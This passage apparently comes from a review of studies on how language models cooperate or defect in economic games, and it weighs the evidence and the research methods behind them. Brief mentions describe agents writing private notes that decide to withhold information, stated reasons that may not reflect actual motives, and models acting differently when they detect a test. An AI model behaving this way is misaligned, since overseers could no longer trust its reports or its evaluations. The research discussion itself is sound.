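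The Claude pair best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it is the same model with reasoning off and on. Its cooperation barely fell with reasoning on. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between them.

Some of the high cooperation rates may come from a preference for the first option, since cooperation was always Option A. Gemini 2.0 Flash also chose Option A in every trial of two games in which that option meant punishing someone. But it gave away an average of 47 points out of 100 in a game without lettered options, so its generosity probably didn't come only from a preference for Option A. GPT-4o chose Option A in just 13 trials of one of the punishment games, so a fixed preference for that option can't explain its cooperation.

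Writing out steps may also have given GPT-4o a goal. The prompt did not specify a goal for the player, and GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps to follow. In one trial, the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so a model following that list would be pursuing a goal as well as thinking for longer.

GPT-4o and o1 also played in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but the whole group earned less as the number of o1 players increased. Nobody had told the models that there would be ten rounds, so o1 had little reason to invest in future cooperation. It also gave up points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else in only 59 trials, compared with GPT-4o's 98. This pattern suggests that o1 was trying to keep its own points rather than to harm others.

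*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models more reason to build up cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. At the start of every round, each player joined one of two groups, only one of which let its members reward and punish each other. The experiment copied an earlier one with people.

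| Player | Average contribution (tokens) | Contributed 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |

The reasoning models contributed less than the others and often free-rode. But o3-mini contributed more on average when the researchers set it to reason harder, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. The figure for high effort comes from a single run, so the rise may not be reliable. Free-riding did not earn the reasoning models more tokens. Groups of o1-mini earned 39.8 tokens per player in each round, compared with 48.1 for groups of GPT-4o.

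Other studies find little or no decline. De Melo and colleagues tested three older models and three newer reasoning models in 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. The older models cooperated between 43% and 57% of the time, and the newer ones between 52% and 57%. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. The comparison between older and newer models is imperfect because, besides differing in training, the newer models had to explain every choice, while the older ones did so only in separate runs.

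Affonso tested two models with and without reasoning in ten cooperation games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general capability and its group's performance. But they tested only eight models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study is a good reason not to assume that more capable models cooperate less, though it is too small to show that capability makes no difference.

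Reasoning may make a model's choices follow the payoffs more closely, which would fit most of these results. It would lead to defection in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation in the harmony game, and conditional cooperation with a generous partner in a repeated game. This idea doesn't easily explain why o1-mini did so badly over 15 rounds. A better test would switch reasoning on and off in a single model across all of these games, as de Melo and colleagues recommend.

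### Written reasons as evidence

Language models can write down their reasons for defecting, but those reasons may not show what motivated the choice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons their players gave. Players whose cooperation increased over the game were 63 percentage points more likely to give cooperative arguments than those whose cooperation declined. The second group referred to the Nash equilibrium 32 points more often and to free-riding 28 points more.

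These differences are weaker evidence than they look, because players will naturally give reasons for whatever they chose, whether that was contributing or keeping the money. The reasons could match the choices equally well if the model chose first and justified its choice afterwards.

One of the paper's examples of cooperative reasoning shows how hard the texts are to classify. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This was an error, because in a group of seven each contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor. Llama also cited the effect its contribution might have on how others rewarded and punished it, so its stated reasons for a seemingly generous choice were partly selfish.

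Yadav and colleagues examined 8,807 private notes that their agents wrote before acting. They found explicit decisions to withhold information, which makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation for the agents' behavior. They accept that such notes may justify a choice rather than cause it, and de Melo and colleagues say the same of their models' explanations. In the collective-risk game, some models correctly wrote that giving nothing would earn more, but contributed anyway.

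A stated reason is more convincing if it predicts what the model does next. If a model's stated reason for defecting is fear, it should cooperate once the other player can no longer defect. If its stated reason for cooperating is fairness, it should still cooperate in the last round. Researchers should also run some games without asking for reasons, as de Melo and colleagues did with the older models, because asking can change the choice.

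### Which people?

Even if the first three premises hold, a model may look selfish only because of which people it is compared with. On average, people defect more often than they cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that always defects makes the most common human choice. Affonso is right that some models cooperate less than any human population in the studies he cites, but a model is more like one person than a population, and many individual people would defect too.

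Whether a model looks selfish also depends on which people it is compared with. A model that cooperated 45% of the time would look selfish compared with the American participants in Karpus and colleagues' experiment, but generous compared with the Japanese participants.

Stakes are harder to match because models don't play for real money, so copying the payoffs from a human experiment doesn't reproduce its stakes. Researchers still can't ignore the size of the numbers, because it can affect how models play. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, o1 cooperated somewhat more when each player started with more points, although it could not spend them.

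De Melo and colleagues made a fairer comparison than most by giving models the same instructions that people had received in an earlier experiment. After accounting for other factors, the partner's strategy explained 96% of the remaining variation in Claude 3.5's cooperation, compared with 18% for people. Repeated runs of one model vary much less than people do, so the same change in average behaviour explains a larger share of the model's variation. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude reacted five times as strongly as people did.

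Two players can also have similar averages but play very differently. In the first five rounds of the AI development race, people made the unsafe choice 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano did so 54% of the time, while the other six language models ranged from 17% to 83%. The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of a person's next choice, with 48% of the weight in a statistical model, but it had 7% of the weight for GPT-5.4-nano.

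Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in these opening rounds. People showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two patterns and 95% of those by GPT-5-nano fit one of three. They conclude that people are more diverse than models. This is true of any one model, but they compared 340 different people with 60 games by copies of the same program. One person who played 60 times might be predictable too. The wide range of averages suggests that a group of different models would be much more varied.

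*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* compares Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes with people in a public goods game. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, widened the spread of contributions but did not reproduce the human mix of strategies. People's contributions fell over the ten rounds, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size.

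### Textbook answers

Teo, who also wrote that study, turns the idea that models recall textbook solutions into a general explanation of how they differ from people. People can't do all the necessary calculations, so they rely on habits and social feelings that lead them away from the solution. In symbols,

y_human = y_strategic + δ
y_LLM = y_strategic

where y_strategic is the textbook choice and δ is the human departure from it. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook cooperation rate is zero, so an average human rate of 37% gives a δ of 37 percentage points. If Teo is right, a model that defects more than people do is reciting an answer, and its defection is not a sign of greed.

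The proposal fits recent models given only the payoffs of a famous game, but Teo's own table contains a counterexample. GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people did in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so it was further from the textbook answer. The Qwen models also departed from the textbook answer by continuing to contribute to the public pool.

Teo allows that models may have a δ of their own in games their training texts don't cover. This could explain why Claude 4.5 Opus cooperates in high-stakes stories, but not why GPT-3.5 cooperated in one of the best-known games. Researchers could also use this exception to explain away almost any result if they decided afterwards which games were familiar. To prevent this, Teo recommends searching public training data for a new game before testing models on it.

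In the follow-up with Qwen, Teo suggests that models recall a general level of cooperation for each type of game rather than an exact solution. The Qwen models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but did not defect in a round the prompt identified as the last. This looks more like a remembered association than a calculation. But some newer models do defect in the last round, so the explanation doesn't apply to all models.

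Teo also proposes giving people and models at least five wordings of the same game, and predicts that people's departures from textbook play will stay about the same while the models' choices change. The experiment would be worth doing even if the theory is wrong, because it tests the second premise in both people and models.

### Is another Prisoner's Dilemma study worth running?

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that games are probably not a reliable measure of how cooperative language models are. Simple games may not predict behaviour in complicated situations, and complicated games make it hard to separate cooperation from general ability. Irrelevant wording affects models' choices, and their training data probably includes discussions of the famous games. Many models are also not very good at pursuing goals, so they may cooperate by accident and give researchers false reassurance.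 Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested.

The Foundation recommends studying one property of an agent at a time, such as whether it keeps promises even when doing so leaves it worse off, or whether it is easy to exploit. Researchers would then measure how each property affects the outcome when agents interact.

The objection is strong against studies that only rank models by how often they defect, but much weaker against experiments that change one feature of a game to test an explanation. For example, the harmony game tests whether a model follows the payoffs, and having the partner cooperate first rules out fear as a reason to defect. Each of these experiments studies a single property, even though the games are simple. The Foundation itself accepts that simulations can test whether agents with known properties behave as predicted.

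Its point about weak strategic ability also applies less to newer models, which cooperated in every harmony game and sometimes wait until the last round to defect. Preventing models from noticing a test is harder, because a payoff table is unlike most of what they would see in ordinary use. Yadav and colleagues' task, in which agents share information to finish their work, is less obviously a test. But it can be hard to tell whether a model that fails such a task was unwilling or unable to help, as o3-mini's results show.
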